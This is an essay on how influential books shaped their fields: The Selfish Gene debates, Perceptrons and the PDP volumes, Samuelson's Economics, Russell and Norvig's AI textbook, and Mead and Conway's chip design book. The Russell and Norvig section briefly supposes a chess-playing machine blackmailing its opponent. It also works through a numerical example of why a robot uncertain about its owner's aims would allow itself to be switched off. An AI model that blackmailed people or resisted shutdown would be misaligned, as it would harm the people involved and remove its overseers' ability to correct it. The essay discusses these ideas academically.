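| First group | 168 | 52 | 80% | 76% |
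| Second group | 18 | 112 | 20% | 14% |
| Both groups | 186 | 164 | 50% | 53% |

Altruists become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the first group grows more. This will not last unless the animals keep forming new groups in which altruists are mostly together.

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer if r measures how much more likely altruists are than others to live among altruists. On average, altruists live in groups that are 68% altruist, and the others in groups that are 32% altruist. So r is the difference, 0.36, and rb is 0.72, which is greater than the c of 0.5. Both methods describe the same births, although they suggest different explanations for them.

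In 2010 Wilson, who had helped make Hamilton's ideas famous, joined the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita in attacking inclusive fitness in *Nature*. They argued that the theory works only under restrictive assumptions, for example that the effects of several helpers add up, and that ordinary models of natural selection can explain insect societies without it. The following year *Nature* printed a reply from 137 signatories, who said that the theory needs no such assumptions and has made successful predictions, such as how animals divide their resources between sons and daughters.

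Much of the disagreement depends on what b and c mean. Hamilton's rule can fail if they are fixed quantities, for instance when two helpers together achieve far more than twice as much as one. If they are statistical averages across the population, the rule can always describe the change correctly, but the averages may shift as altruists become more common, so a biologist has to know a great deal about the population before using them. The 137 signatures show how many researchers valued inclusive fitness, but they do not settle how useful such a general rule is for making predictions. Signing also did not mean endorsing Dawkins's view, since in inclusive fitness theory the individual, not the gene, is what appears to have a goal.

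### The view at fifty

The anniversary in 2026 revived several of these arguments. In *Nature*, the historian Nathaniel Comfort criticised the determinism he found in the book and its picture of organisms as passive vehicles, and advised readers to choose books with a broader view. Coyne answered on his blog in *Nathaniel Comfort’s misguided take on The Selish Gene at 50*. Comfort favours an "extended" theory of evolution that gives more weight to how organisms develop and change their surroundings. Coyne thinks existing theory already covers nearly all of this. For example, beavers change their surroundings by building dams, which Dawkins had already used to show how far the effects of genes can reach.

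In *We've got biology wrong, and that's why the Human Genome Project failed*, Noble, Noble and Bourret object that genes are tools of the cell, not its controllers. This is a fair criticism of Dawkins's more colourful language, in which genes "created us, body and mind" and steer their survival machines by remote control. It is a much weaker criticism of his central argument, which requires only heritable differences that affect how many copies survive. In his epilogue to the new edition, which Andrew Brown quotes in Church Times, Dawkins says that the study of heredity does not depend on what genes are made of.

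The gene's-eye view is familiar to biologists, but most do not use it as their everyday way of thinking. Ågren, who published a history of it in 2021, believes that most of his colleagues still think first about organisms. In 2018, some 2,700 people attended a joint congress on evolution in Montpellier, the largest such meeting in history. Only six of its 78 symposia drew fewer submissions than the one on genetic conflicts, where the gene's-eye view is most useful.

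Ford Doolittle, who co-wrote the other 1980 paper on selfish DNA, says in *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025) that people often dismiss Dawkins's books as too reductionist. He still considers the gene's-eye view the version of natural selection that can explain something as complex as an eye. He now argues on Darwinian grounds that selection can act on whole communities of species, and perhaps on Gaia, the Earth and its living things as one system. Dawkins had argued against the Gaia hypothesis in *The Extended Phenotype*.

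## Two books and the fall and return of neural networks

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) is famous for driving people out of neural networks, whereas *The Selfish Gene* is supposed to have brought people into its subject. Rumelhart and McClelland's two-volume collection *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), known as the PDP volumes, is often credited with bringing people back to neural networks.

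### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, described the perceptron in 1958. It had a grid of light sensors, which he called the retina. Each unit in the next layer looked at some of the sensors and was either on (1) or off (0). An output unit multiplied each of these values, x, by a weight, w, added up the results, and switched on if the sum exceeded a threshold θ:

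w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

The perceptron learned by changing its weights. It raised the weights of the active units if the output was off when it should have been on, and lowered them after the opposite mistake. Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights gives the right answer for every example, this procedure finds such a set after a finite number of corrections.

In July 1958 the US Navy, which funded the work, showed the press a computer simulation of the perceptron. It correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field 97 times out of 100. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt later compared the newspapers to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that the same perceptron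 could not have told squares from triangles, because it compared images by how much they overlapped on the retina, not by their shape. Rosenblatt acknowledged this in his papers.

### Exclusive-or in four inequalities

Exclusive-or means "one or the other, but not both". A unit that computes it has to be on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, which gives four conditions:

- Both inputs off: 0 ≤ θ
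- Only the first on: w₁ > θ
- Only the second on: w₂ > θ
- Both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. By the first condition θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ, and w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights work.

An extra layer solves the problem. Unit A switches on if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and unit B switches on if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. The output unit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, and switches on if the weighted sum is greater than 0.5.

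| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers in the 1960s knew that extra layers would help neural networks solve the exclusive-or problem, though many people have heard that this problem ended research in the field. *The Perceptron Controversy*, an online history, recounts that its writer designed a two-layer solution within minutes of first hearing this story.

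### What Minsky and Papert proved

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are on. Minsky and Papert wanted to know what happens to such problems as the retina grows. If one first-layer unit could compute any function of the whole retina, it would make the rest of the perceptron unnecessary. They therefore asked how many points each unit needs as input, and called the smallest sufficient number the "order" of a property.

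Minsky and Papert show in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that some properties, such as convexity, have a low order. Convexity has an order of at most 3 because a shape is convex if the midpoint between any two of its points also belongs to it. Each unit can check two points and their midpoint, and the output unit only has to check that no unit found a midpoint outside the shape.

Parity has the highest order possible, because at least one unit must be connected to every point on the retina. Suppose that each unit is connected to at most k of the retina's N points. Parity depends only on the number of black points, n, so we can average the perceptron's sum over every rearrangement of the points and still get the right answers. This average is a polynomial in n of degree at most k. As n goes from 0 to N, the answer changes at every step, so the average must cross the threshold N times.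 Such a polynomial can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least N. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some unit needs 10,000 connections.

Minsky and Papert also studied connectedness, meaning whether a figure is all in one piece. Their simplest proof is about units that each cover only a small area. It starts with a long figure in two pieces. Redrawing either end joins the pieces, but redrawing both leaves two pieces again. No unit covers both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the sum, whether or not the other is made. Each change alone must push the sum over the threshold, so both amounts are positive. The two changes together therefore also push it over, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece. Even if units can take input from points anywhere on a 100 by 100 retina, some need input from many hundreds of points.

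An ordinary computer program can easily solve the problem by erasing one black point and everything connected to it, then checking whether any black is left. Minsky and Papert emphasized this comparison. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the cover of *Perceptrons* showed one connected and one unconnected figure that readers could hardly tell apart. Block's reply is good if the goal is to imitate human vision, but not if it is to build the most capable machine.

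### What they only suspected

The theorems are about perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights. On deeper networks, Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and acknowledged that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem.

They had some reason for pessimism, because nobody knew a good way to train the earlier layers. When the output was wrong, Rosenblatt's rule showed how to change the weights leading into the output unit, but not which earlier units had caused the error. Since each unit was either on or off, a small change to an earlier weight usually made no difference to the output, so trial and error was little help.

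Minsky may have kept his doubts for decades. A comment under his name on the discussion page *Marvin Minsky* calls the exclusive-or result "fairly trivial" and says, without proof, that to recognise connectedness even a multilayer network without loops would need about as many layers as the retina has points. This guess is wrong, because a network can first find which points are joined by paths of one step, then of two, four, eight and so on. The number of layers then grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, although the network needs a huge number of units.

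### Whether *Perceptrons* killed the field

Lehigh University's library exhibit *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* gives the usual account, that the book of that name made neural networks unpopular for a time. Minsky gave the same account in 1981, when he told *The New Yorker* that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

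Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that the field was in crisis by the mid-1960s. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford could not train its multilayer networks and was instead successfully applying its learning rule to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost the funding for its neural network machine in 1966 and turned to robotics. Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons at Cornell but could not get money for a large one.

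Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office could offer a project $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and rules. Denicoff knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out. He also doubted that more money would necessarily have helped. From 1965, growth in American science funding slowed and officials wanted more practical results.

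Rosenblatt knew about the perceptron's limits before Minsky and Papert wrote about them. His 1962 book lists 15 unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers. One of the problems that worried him most was how to separate a figure from its background, which is closely related to connectedness.

These dates weaken the case that the book caused the field's decline, but Minsky could still have contributed to it. He had been arguing with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s and had published some of his criticisms in 1961. He and Papert began working on their proofs in about 1963, partly because they thought neural networks were wasting research money. Olazaran thinks their arguments had already damaged the field by the time the book appeared.

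The book's main effect was probably on what outsiders believed. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people took the proofs to show that neural networks could make no further progress, and that this reading became the official one because symbolic AI was gaining institutions, money and authority. The book closed a dispute that symbolic AI was already winning. Widrow thought most of its results were irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had studied, but he had moved on to other work and did not reply. Block replied, with little effect. Rosenblatt drowned in a boating accident in 1971.

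Olazaran's interviews and documents show that researchers had a technical reason to leave neural networks, because they could not train networks with several adjustable layers. Widrow's group had run into this difficulty regardless of what anyone thought of symbolic AI. Olazaran goes further than his evidence requires when he holds, as a matter of method, that one side's technical superiority can never explain how a scientific dispute ends, since the dispute itself decides which side is superior.

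Some research continued. Stephen Grossberg worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975 and remembers "political hostility" from Minsky and Papert. James Anderson was developing network models of memory by 1968 and later influenced Rumelhart and McClelland.

The time the field lost is hard to estimate. In the comments on *The Perceptron Controversy*, one person imagines a 1960s machine with 10,000 magnetic weights, each updated 10,000 times a second. By the figures given there, it could have trained TD-Gammon, a strong backgammon program of the 1990s, in two or three days. A computer engineer replies that such hardware would have been very expensive and that networks of this size had few uses. If the estimate is roughly right, the training method was a bigger obstacle to small networks than the hardware.

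### Minsky and Papert's reply

Minsky and Papert published an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988, when neural networks were popular again. They rejected the story that they had interrupted a promising line of research, and said progress had already nearly stopped for lack of adequate theory. Their account fits most of Olazaran's dates, but not Minsky's 1981 boast. They also denied that the revival was a revolution, and complained that the new networks had succeeded mainly on small problems, which was little evidence of how they would perform on large ones.

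Papert was more candid about their motives. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, an essay of the same year, he told the story as a fairy tale about two daughters of cybernetics, one natural and one artificial, with DARPA's money at stake. He admitted there had been "some hostility" behind the book, but said more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do. He blamed AI researchers for wanting a single verdict on each method, which led them to treat a proof about one kind of network as a proof about all of them.

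### Back-propagation

The best-known chapter of the PDP volumes, by Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, explains how to train the earlier layers. Their method, back-propagation, replaces the on-off threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight slightly changes the output. It then uses calculus to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error.

In the smallest possible example, an input x passes through a weight v to a middle unit, whose value h passes through a weight w to the output y. The middle unit applies the smooth curve, and the output is simply y = wh. If the target is t and we measure the error as ½(y − t)², a small increase in each weight changes the error at these rates:

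- for w: (y − t) × h
- for v: (y − t) × w × h(1 − h) × x

To calculate the second rate, we start with the error at the output and carry it back through w to the middle unit. Suppose x = 1, v = 0, w = 2 and t = 0. The smooth curve gives h = 0.5, so y = 1 and the error is 0.5. Both rates are also 0.5. Subtracting a tenth of its rate from each weight changes w to 1.95 and v to −0.05, which reduces the error to about 0.45. Training a large network applies the same steps to every weight, adding up the effects along all the paths to the output, and repeats them over many examples.

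The mathematics behind back-propagation was not new. Control engineers had used similar calculations in the 1960s, and the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 Harvard dissertation and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at versions of it by 1985. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that networks trained this way develop their own useful features in the middle layers. They also trained networks on exclusive-or and parity, and declared that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer networks had been misplaced. But they had no theorem to guarantee success, and back-propagation can get stuck with weights that no small change will improve, even though better ones exist.

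### How the PDP volumes taught

Rumelhart and McClelland began meeting with colleagues twice a week in San Diego in January 1982. They expected to finish a book in six months, but it took four years. The finished work has 26 chapters by 16 contributors, including Francis Crick, who by then was studying the brain. The editors hoped mainly to reach psychologists, but also wrote for computer scientists and neuroscientists. They told readers not to read the volumes straight through, and included a chapter on the necessary algebra.

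The chapters teach largely through working models. One model of memory stores many examples in the same set of connections. After training on many slightly different dogs, it responds strongly to the typical dog, even though that exact dog was not among them.

The most famous model learns the past tenses of English verbs. In *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, Rogers and McClelland (2014) describe the rival theory that the mind has a rule that adds "-ed" and a separate list of exceptions. They object that many exceptions partly follow the rule. "Kept" and "said", for example, change the vowel but keep the usual final sound. The network has no separate rule or list, so each verb affects how it treats similar ones. It first learned ten common verbs. When 410 others were added, it started making mistakes such as adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, as children do,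 and then gradually recovered.

In 1988 the linguists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied that the mistakes came from the sudden change in the list of verbs, and that children hear no such change. They also noted that the network gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". The network had only one layer of adjustable weights, and Rumelhart and McClelland trained it with Rosenblatt's rule from the 1960s.

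In 1988 McClelland and Rumelhart published a handbook with exercises and floppy disks containing the programs. Readers could run the models, change them and see what went wrong. This gave them some of the practice that physicists had got from a postdoc who knew Feynman's diagrams.

*Attaining landmark status* (2019) attributes the success of the PDP volumes partly to good timing and to a form of publication that helped them circulate. It also finds that the volumes were ambiguous about how closely the models resembled real brains, which let them address a very wide audience. Psychologists could treat the networks as theories of the mind, and engineers could ignore the brain. Ceccarelli found the same kind of ambiguity in Schrödinger, but the PDP volumes also gave readers a method they could use whichever interpretation they preferred.

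### The revival of the 1980s

*Reflections on connectionist modeling* (2023) says that the PDP volumes largely launched the revival of neural networks. Some researchers saw the volumes before publication, and one recalls in the same paper that a copy in a ring binder arrived in the lab in 1985. Before then, a graduate course could still cover practically every article ever written about networks of artificial neurons. The volumes were in their twelfth printing by 1999.

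Olazaran collected attendance figures for the early meetings:

| Meeting | Date | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara | 1985 | 60 |
| Snowbird, Utah | April 1986 | 160 |
| San Diego, first international conference | June 1987 | 1,500 |
| Second international conference | 1988 | 2,200 |

He cites another count of about 200 neural network researchers in 1986 and 1,200 in 1988. *Two Societies Wage War Over Fertile Turf Of Hot, Young Field*, in The Scientist, described two organisations fighting over who would run the conferences and journals. DARPA, which had passed over Rosenblatt, approved a $33 million programme.

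The steepest growth came after the PDP volumes, but other work also contributed. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories as states of low energy, and his work attracted other physicists to the field. The American Institute of Physics organised the 1985 and 1986 meetings in the table. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg also drew attention with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. After training with back-propagation on 1,024 words, it was 95% accurate, and it was 78% accurate on new text from the same speaker.

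In a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers, about 34% came from electrical engineering and 19% from the physical sciences, but only 5% from psychology and cognitive science, the fields for which the PDP volumes were written. This suggests that the volumes' intended readers were not the main newcomers to neural networks. The survey may have missed psychologists who used the models without calling themselves neural network researchers. The engineers may still have learned back-propagation from the volumes, or from the short version that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in *Nature* in 1986.

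### Deep learning and the Nobel Prize

Interest in neural networks declined again in the 1990s, although back-propagation was widely known by then. The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. They trained it with back-propagation on 1.2 million labelled images, using two graphics processors made for video games. The network's top five guesses did not include the right answer 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the next best entry.

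They had also made technical improvements, but their network would have been impractical in 1986, when no such collection of images existed and computers were far slower. The PDP volumes therefore deserve little direct credit for the timing of the surge, but they gave researchers a common method and a reason to keep working on it. Rogers and McClelland point out that deep networks build on key ideas from the volumes. Hinton is also a direct link, since he co-wrote several chapters and later taught Krizhevsky and Sutskever.

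The later success of multilayer networks also showed that Minsky and Papert had guessed wrong about them in 1969. Their theorems about single-layer perceptrons are still true.

Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The committee emphasised Hopfield's 1982 network and the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton developed with Sejnowski and David Ackley. The Boltzmann machine has its own chapter in the PDP volumes. Rumelhart was ineligible because he had died in 2011. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that the committee had neglected earlier work, including a network much like Hopfield's that Shun-ichi Amari had published in 1972, when *Perceptrons* had supposedly ended neural network research.

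## Textbooks that set what a field teaches

A textbook usually reaches people before they have formed views on its subject. Students in introductory economics rarely have a theory of unemployment already, and they have to solve the textbook's problems to pass the course. Many psychologists who read the PDP volumes, by contrast, already had views about how the mind works, and Pinker and Prince answered with a rival theory. The PDP handbook also had exercises, but its readers mostly chose to do them.

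### Kuhn on learning from exercises

The historian Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of science textbooks in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists learn a theory mainly by working through standard problems. In a postscript written in 1969, he used Newton's law f = ma as an example. For a falling stone, the law becomes

mg = m d²s/dt²

where s is the distance fallen and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pendulum of length l at an angle θ, it becomes

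mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

A student cannot get from f = ma to either equation by algebra alone, because they also have to see which force and which acceleration matter. After enough problems, a student can recognise that a new situation resembles a pendulum, often without being able to say how. Exercises can therefore teach some of the tacit knowledge that the surrounding text leaves out.

Kuhn also thought that textbooks mislead students about the history of science. After a scientific revolution, authors rewrite them so that earlier scientists seem to have been working on today's problems. Wray (2024), in *"Textbook Science" before and after Structure*, notes that Kuhn saw the textbook version of science as misleading but also as driving everyday research. Patton, in *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice*, writes that textbook training is key to Kuhn's explanation of why scientists from rival traditions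 fail to understand each other.

According to Kuhn, a textbook contains what a scientific community has agreed on. Yann Giraud, a historian of economics who studied Paul Samuelson's *Economics* through Samuelson's papers, gives a reason to doubt this. He found that the publisher, other interested parties and the market all shaped the book, and he warns historians not to assume that its contents reflect what Samuelson intended. For the same reason, they may not reflect what researchers agreed on. This objection probably matters less for physics, since few businessmen have strong opinions about what physics textbooks teach.

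### Samuelson's multiplier

In 1945 MIT required 800 third-year students to take economics, and they hated it. Samuelson (1997), in *Credo of a Lucky Textbook Author*, recalls that department head Ralph Freeman asked him to write a text the students would like. Samuelson, then about 30, was a mathematical theorist. He had shown no interest in policy until he met the economist Alvin Hansen at Harvard, according to Oxford University Press (2017).

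After 5,000 American banks had failed, the best-selling textbooks of the 1930s still taught Say's law, which holds that producing goods creates enough income to buy them, so the economy as a whole cannot lack demand for long. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1936 that total spending determines how much an economy produces, and that output can settle at a level that leaves many people out of work.

A central part of his argument is the multiplier. Suppose people spend 80 cents of every extra dollar they receive, so that their "marginal propensity to consume" is 0.8. A company spends an extra $100 on a new factory. The builders and suppliers who receive the money spend $80 of it, the people who receive that spend $64, and so on:

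100 + 80 + 64 + 51.20 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500

Total income rises by $500, five times the original spending.

Samuelson turned this into a diagram that students could redraw. The horizontal axis shows national income and the vertical axis shows spending. A line at 45 degrees marks the points where the two are equal. A second, flatter line shows how much households, businesses and the government plan to spend at each level of income, and the economy settles where the lines cross.

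For example, suppose an economy has no government, households spend $100 billion plus 0.8 of national income, Y, and businesses invest $100 billion. Planned spending in billions is 200 + 0.8Y, which equals Y when income is $1,000 billion. If businesses invest $20 billion more, the second line moves up by $20 billion and income rises to $1,100 billion.

If income starts again at $1,000 billion but households instead try to save $20 billion more at every level of income, planned spending falls to 180 + 0.8Y and income falls to $900 billion. Households still save only $100 billion in total, the same as before, because saving has to equal what businesses invest. Economists call this the paradox of thrift. A student who has done the multiplier exercise can find this result by changing one number, though it sounds implausible in words.

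Samuelson says he invented the 45-degree diagram, but that the idea was already "lurking there" in the words and mathematics of Keynes and his colleague Richard Kahn. The diagram's assumptions are easy to forget. It works only if some workers are idle and prices are stable, since otherwise extra spending mostly raises prices. It also leaves out interest rates, an omission Samuelson thought reasonable in 1948 because the government was holding rates fixed.

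### The attacks on Tarshis and Samuelson

Before Samuelson's textbook appeared, Lorie Tarshis, a Canadian who had attended Keynes's lectures at Cambridge, introduced American beginners to Keynes in *The Elements of Economics* (1947). *The "Textbook Controversy"* calls it the first Keynesian textbook in the United States and describes its fate as political suppression. In August 1947 the National Economic Council, a conservative pressure group, published a hostile review by the novelist Rose Wilder Lane, with a list of the colleges that had adopted the book, and other critics joined in. Samuelson thought the book "very good" and said it sold well for a year before the attacks almost killed it.

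Samuelson knew about the attack on Tarshis, but he was already under pressure himself. Members of MIT's governing board were attacking his draft before Lane's review appeared, according to Economics in the Rear-View Mirror's *M.I.T. Wingnut inspiration for Du Pont's crusade against Paul Samuelson's textbook, 1947*, a collection of letters with commentary.

Giraud (2011), in *The Political Economy of Textbook Writing*, follows the dispute through the archives. In July 1947 Walter Beadle, a DuPont executive who chaired a committee reviewing the department, sent Freeman a list of passages he thought too favourable to government. Samuelson answered politely that he could reword six of the ten and had already changed three others. None of the passages Beadle quoted is in the published book. Another committee member wondered whether Samuelson belonged to a subversive society.

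MIT's president, Karl Compton, told Beadle that if either of them went beyond advice and criticism, there would be mass resignations. But he also told Beadle that Lane's review of Tarshis seemed "an exceedingly effective statement". Freeman later explained to Compton that Keynesianism could mean a set of concepts or a set of policies, and that economists who used the same concepts might recommend quite different policies.

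Samuelson's book relies on the same distinction. He specified when Keynes's theory applied and when the older one did, and critics complained that he wrote as if he had a lawyer at his elbow. He came to think the critics had helped him, because the qualifications improved the economics.

The attacks continued after publication, so in 1952 Samuelson, two colleagues and the publisher, McGraw-Hill, brought out a companion volume of readings by writers ranging from Karl Marx to the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Negotiating the "Middle-of-the-Road" Position*, Giraud (2014) argues that Samuelson constructed his moderate position deliberately, with help from MIT and McGraw-Hill. Given that help, it is hard to credit the book's survival to his careful wording alone. MIT's leaders also kept mentioning to his critics that he had won a major prize from the American Economic Association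 in December 1947.

### How *Economics* changed

McGraw-Hill had printed 45,000 copies of *Economics* by August 1948, an exceptional number for an economics text. Within a few years 215 institutions had adopted it as their main introductory textbook. The sixth edition (1964) sold more than 440,000 copies in three years. *Paul Samuelson*, an article presenting the views of followers of the land reformer Henry George, reports that the book went through nineteen editions and was eventually translated into about 40 languages. George's followers blame it for teaching generations of students to treat land as just another kind of capital.

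In the third edition (1955), Samuelson introduced what he called the "neoclassical synthesis". He argued that a country could reach full employment through different combinations of budget and central bank policy. For example, it could run a budget surplus while low interest rates encouraged businesses to invest. He and the economist James Tobin used this reasoning to urge Democratic politicians to favour investment over consumption, although his critics considered him an enemy of saving.

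Samuelson later dropped the phrase, partly because it sounded complacent. He had feared stagflation, when prices and unemployment rise together, and from the mid-1960s he saw it happen. The 45-degree diagram cannot show stagflation, because spending in it is either too low, which causes unemployment, or too high, which causes inflation. Samuelson says none of the competing theories had a good remedy either.

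Other changes had more to do with readers than with the economy. In the late 1960s, young radical economists attacked Samuelson's textbook for ignoring class and power. Samuelson and his editors tried to respond without giving up his mildly liberal views (Giraud 2020). McGraw-Hill asked radicals for reports on the text, and the ninth edition (1973) added a chapter on Marx. One radical reviewer complained that Samuelson had buried Marx in mathematics.

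Samuelson told Compton in 1947 that 90% of active academic economists under 50 had been using his methods for the past decade. He was defending himself, but if he was even roughly right, his textbook described what younger researchers already did and was ahead only of what colleges taught. Someone else would probably have updated college teaching if he hadn't. Samuelson thought he might have stuck to mathematical economics if Tarshis's book had been available in 1945.

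How much students remembered is less clear. Giraud cites a 1965 study by George Leland Bach and Phillip Saunders, who gave a simple economics test to high school social studies teachers. Taking an introductory course had made no significant difference to their scores. A textbook may therefore mostly affect the few students who become economists and keep doing the exercises.

### Russell and Norvig's rational agent

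Before Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995, AI students often studied search, logic, probability and learning as separate subjects. Russell and Norvig organised them around the rational agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses the action with the best expected outcome. A delivery robot with a perfect map needs search to find the shortest route. If its sensors are unreliable, it also needs probability to work out where it is, and if it doesn't know what its actions will do, it has to learn.

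Most of the techniques in the 1995 textbook came from other people. Russell and Norvig contributed the arrangement, which made it natural to ask how any given technique helps an agent act well.

MIRI (2013), a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, reported that 1,200 universities used the book and that it was the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science. The profile *Russell, Stuart* on a CERN website lists 1,400 universities in 128 countries and translations into 14 languages. Pearson, the publisher, now claims that more than 1,500 universities use it.

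A course included in these counts as using a textbook may not depend on it much. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, compares an introductory course at the University of Washington Bothell in 2023 and 2026. Both syllabuses listed Russell and Norvig, but Pisan says the course actually relied on projects, class exercises and his own materials.

### Changing the objective

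Early in the 2020 edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig argue against an assumption behind most of the book. In what they call the standard model, people give a machine a complete objective and the machine pursues it. This works for chess, where the rules define winning. But a self-driving car whose only objective was safety would never leave the garage, and nobody can say in advance exactly how much risk or annoyance to other drivers is acceptable. Even in chess, a sufficiently capable machine designed only to win might blackmail its opponent.

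They propose that machines should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing the owner 10. (The numbers are invented.)

- If it acts at once, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
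- If it waits and lets the owner stop a bad plan, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

A robot that was certain the plan was good would expect 10 points whether it waited or not, so it would have no reason to leave the decision to the owner. The argument also depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner chooses wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, no better than acting at once.

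In 2020 Russell and Norvig were trying to lead the field. Their new model closely follows the principles Russell had set out the year before in *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers. They concede that almost all AI research to date, and almost all the technical material in their own book, uses the standard model. The new model appears in parts of four later chapters, on decisions, on several agents acting together, on learning from rewards, and on philosophy and ethics. If Kuhn was right about exercises, this is a weak position, because a student may read in chapter 1 that fixed objectives are a mistake and then spend the term writing programs that pursue them.

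This seems to be roughly what happens in the few courses with published details. A fall 2023 reading list from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign includes chapter 1 of the 2020 edition but none of the four later chapters. For a spring 2026 course, Longwood University's *Books for the course* still lists the third edition, which predates the change. That edition covers ethics and risks only briefly, in one section, according to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017).

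Pisan's students wrote about the value-alignment problem in 2026, but after playing a browser game in which an AI makes paperclips at any cost. The curriculum guidelines in ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) include human oversight in the core for all computer science students, but not inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring people's preferences from their choices. Some teaching now includes alignment as a discussion topic, but there is little sign so far that the 2020 edition has changed the technical exercises.

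### Mead and Conway's shared chips

*Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980), by Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, changed what students did as well as what they read. It covers very large-scale integration, the design of chips with many thousands of transistors. In the 1970s most chip designers worked for semiconductor companies. They had to know the factory well because each manufacturing process had its own long list of rules for the width and spacing of circuit parts.

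Mead and Conway replaced these lists with a short set of rules in multiples of a single length, λ (lambda), which depended on how precisely a factory could work. A metal wire, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide. If λ was 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), the minimum was 9 micrometres. When a better process reduced λ to 1 micrometre, the same drawing produced a wire 3 micrometres wide. Students could therefore design a chip without knowing which factory would make it, but their designs wasted some space because the minimum sizes had to be large enough to suit many processes.

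Conway taught a course from a draft of the book at MIT in the autumn of 1978, and the students received working chips early the next year. In the autumn of 1979, instructors at 12 universities ran similar courses. Their students and colleagues sent designs over the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, to Conway's group, which combined 82 projects by 124 designers to share the cost of manufacture. The chips came back in early January 1980, 29 days after the deadline. By 1983 more than 100 universities were teaching the method.

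Conway had also written a detailed guide for instructors, based on her MIT lectures. Like Dyson's lecture notes, it helped people teach a method they had not learned in person. Designers could then test the chips they got back to see whether their circuits worked.

Of these textbooks, Mead and Conway's most clearly changed a field's methods, because the change is visible in the chips that students made. The physics of transistors was well known, and engineers had already put several designs on one chip. But Mead and Conway devised their simplified rules largely so that outsiders could learn to design chips, so the book led the change in universities. It shares the credit with the rest of the effort, including DARPA, which paid for much of the work. A student with only the book could have drawn a chip but would have had no affordable way to get it made.

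Commercial designers had less reason to switch, because wasted space costs money when a company makes millions of chips. The rules also became less accurate as some parts of a chip shrank faster than others. But some of the early designs succeeded commercially. One 1979 project was a prototype of James Clark's Geometry Engine, a chip for three-dimensional graphics. Clark later founded the computer company Silicon Graphics to sell machines based on it.

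## How to tell whether a book moved a field

Few expository works leave evidence of their influence as clear as the chips that Mead and Conway's students made. To judge whether *What Is Life?* or *The Selfish Gene* changed a science, historians rely mostly on memoirs, citation counts and dates, all of which can mislead.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Scientists usually credit a book long after reading it, as with most of the tributes to *What Is Life?*, and they may gain something by doing so. Memoirs are also one-sided, because a physicist who read the book in 1946 and stayed in physics had no reason to write about it.

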